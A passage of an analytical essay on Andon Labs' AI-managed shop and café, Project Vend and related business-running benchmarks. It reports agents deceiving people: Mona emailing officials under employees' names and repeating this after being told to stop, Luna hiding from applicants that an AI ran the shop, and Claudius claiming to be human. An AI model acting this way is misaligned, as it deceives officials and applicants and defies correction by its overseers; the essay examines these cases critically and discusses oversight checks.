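| Mona bought eggs for a café without a stove | No sight of the premises | A list of the kitchen equipment |
| Luna kept asking a clerk to remove a loose coaster that was really a built-in electrical cover | Poor sight, then memory | A saved note of the clerk's answer |
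| A clerk was late for 17 shifts | The clerk, then Luna's memory | The handbook in Luna's daily instructions |

Half of these involve memory. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to save what matters and look it up when it needs it. People in offices solve the same problem with handbooks, rotas and stock lists. An agent that directs people continuously still needs documents, and has to be better at consulting them than Luna was.

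Only the last failure started with the staff. Elsewhere, the staff prevented harm by refusing to follow the agent's instructions. Felix Carson, a clerk in San Francisco, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores an order to check something in the back because doing so would leave the shop floor unattended. Carson chose which instructions to follow, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs had done with their AI adviser, but he could see things that Luna couldn't.

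Two other cases were more worrying than a bad order. Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human name. PYMNTS reports that after someone told Mona to stop, it did the same under a different colleague's name. Luna didn't say in its job advertisements that an AI ran the shop, and didn't always mention it in interviews unless the applicant asked. It said that disclosing this would probably deter good applicants.

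Both agents chose what to tell people for its predicted effect, which is outcome-steering. The goals were modest and the reasoning was visible, but officials and applicants still received false or incomplete information. An approval step would easily have caught Mona's emails, since employees know which emails they have written. The job advertisement would have been harder to catch because a reviewer would have had to notice that something was missing, which judges in Ought's film-review experiment failed to do.

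### Documents and same-day answers

Luna could send much of its work to a human manager as a document. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post for Andon Market's readers, Luna lists dozens of daily decisions about suppliers, prices, stock, staff schedules, the website and social media. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and agreed to sell some artists' work on commission. A manager could read all of that the next morning without the delay harming the business. The handbook, the brand and the job advertisements could have waited a week.

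Reading them wouldn't cost much either. If Luna makes 40 decisions a day and a clerk paid $22 an hour spends a minute checking each one, that comes to about $15 a day. A shop with sales of $110 couldn't afford that, but it couldn't afford the clerk's wages either. A profitable shop could easily afford the checking.

Some decisions need an answer the same day, such as who covers for a sick clerk, whether someone can leave early, or what to do about a delivery that hasn't arrived. Luna seems to handle at least some of these well. Carson called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees need time off. An agent that answers at any hour can be tiring to work for, though. The barista in Stockholm was happy with his pay but complained about his right to disconnect from work.

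Serving customers needs even faster answers, and Luna mostly made it harder. When SFGATE's reporter wanted to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it. The reporter had to order by telephone from Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The customers who wanted the mugs, two staff members from a hospital's digital psychiatry division, spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over broken payment links and contradictory instructions. When the mugs finally arrived, they were broken. In both cases someone in the shop could have taken the money, and the sale depended on a quick answer from Luna only because Andon Labs had put Luna in charge of the till.

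Carson described the job as "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Taylor's planning department received a written record from every workman each day, whereas Luna has only its cameras and whatever the clerks choose to tell it. Luna could probably gain more from a daily report from the clerks than from giving them more orders.

### Project Vend and businesses without staff

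Andon Labs and Anthropic had started smaller in 2025 with Project Vend. An agent they named Claudius chose and priced the goods for a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, and people stocked the shelves. Claudius lost money. Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its team regularly stepped in. The agents handled small tasks well, but planned badly over longer periods and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One customer asked an agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent then seemed to prioritize raising those scores over making money, and offered customers credit on terms that were very bad for the shop.

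Anthropic's researchers still thought AI middle managers were plausibly on the way. Their reason, quoted by TIME journalist Perrigo, was that an AI manager only has to match human performance at a lower cost. Neither the lunchroom shop nor Andon Market had a human manager for comparison, so neither shop shows whether an AI manager can do that.

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and gave Claudius other agents to work with and new tools, including customer records and a way to track stock. Claudius then ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because Anthropic changed so much at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better records. Claudius remained naive about contracts and impostors. In December 2025,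 reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock.

*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. It attributes much of the trouble at the shop and the café to high rent and wages. A vending machine requires little spending on either, and one in a lunchroom has the same customers every day. The agents may have improved a great deal and still lose money because they moved on to a harder kind of business.

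In a later test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* from December 2026, three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, including $65 spent on advertising, but it sold nothing. A business that printed funeral programmes at short notice made two sales and lost $503. Agents can therefore lose money even when they have no staff to pay, but the test was very short, and few new firms would earn back their advertising in just over three days.

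### Publicity and subsidy

Andon Labs gains from attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. In September Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the software it uses to run its businesses, through a waiting list. The company has published plenty of embarrassing failures, so it is not simply hiding bad news. But readers hear far more about incidents like the 120 eggs than about weeks in which every delivery arrived, because the incidents make better stories. Reporters who visited the shop confirm the weak sales and the awkward telephone, but they too had come to see something unusual.

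The subsidy also changes how people behave. An owner who needed the income would have replaced the stock or closed the shop long ago. The founders said at the start that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative, according to a *Business Insider* report that SFist (2026) summarises. Clerks with guaranteed pay have less to fear from a bad decision by Luna, and perhaps less reason to do what it tells them. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Andon Labs also steps in when something goes badly wrong, so nobody knows how long the lateness would have continued without the reminder.

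The model behind Luna has changed too. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its account of the dismissal and TechFeed names Opus 4.8, but the screen in December showed Fable 5.2. Reports from April are therefore poor evidence about Luna today.

Even one business is enough to show that an agent can find suppliers, hire people and open a shop to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed a labour inspection. Few people would have expected this a year earlier, when the agent made false claims about itself, such as that it was wearing a blazer.

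To measure what continuous direction adds, Andon Labs could compare weeks when Luna directs the clerks with weeks when a human manager receives Luna's written plan on Monday morning and has no further contact with Luna until the following Monday. Suppose sales average $110 a day and vary from day to day by about as much. After 90 days of each arrangement, a difference of less than about $32 a day, or 30%, could easily be chance. To detect a smaller benefit, Andon Labs would need to attract more customers to the shop or run several shops.
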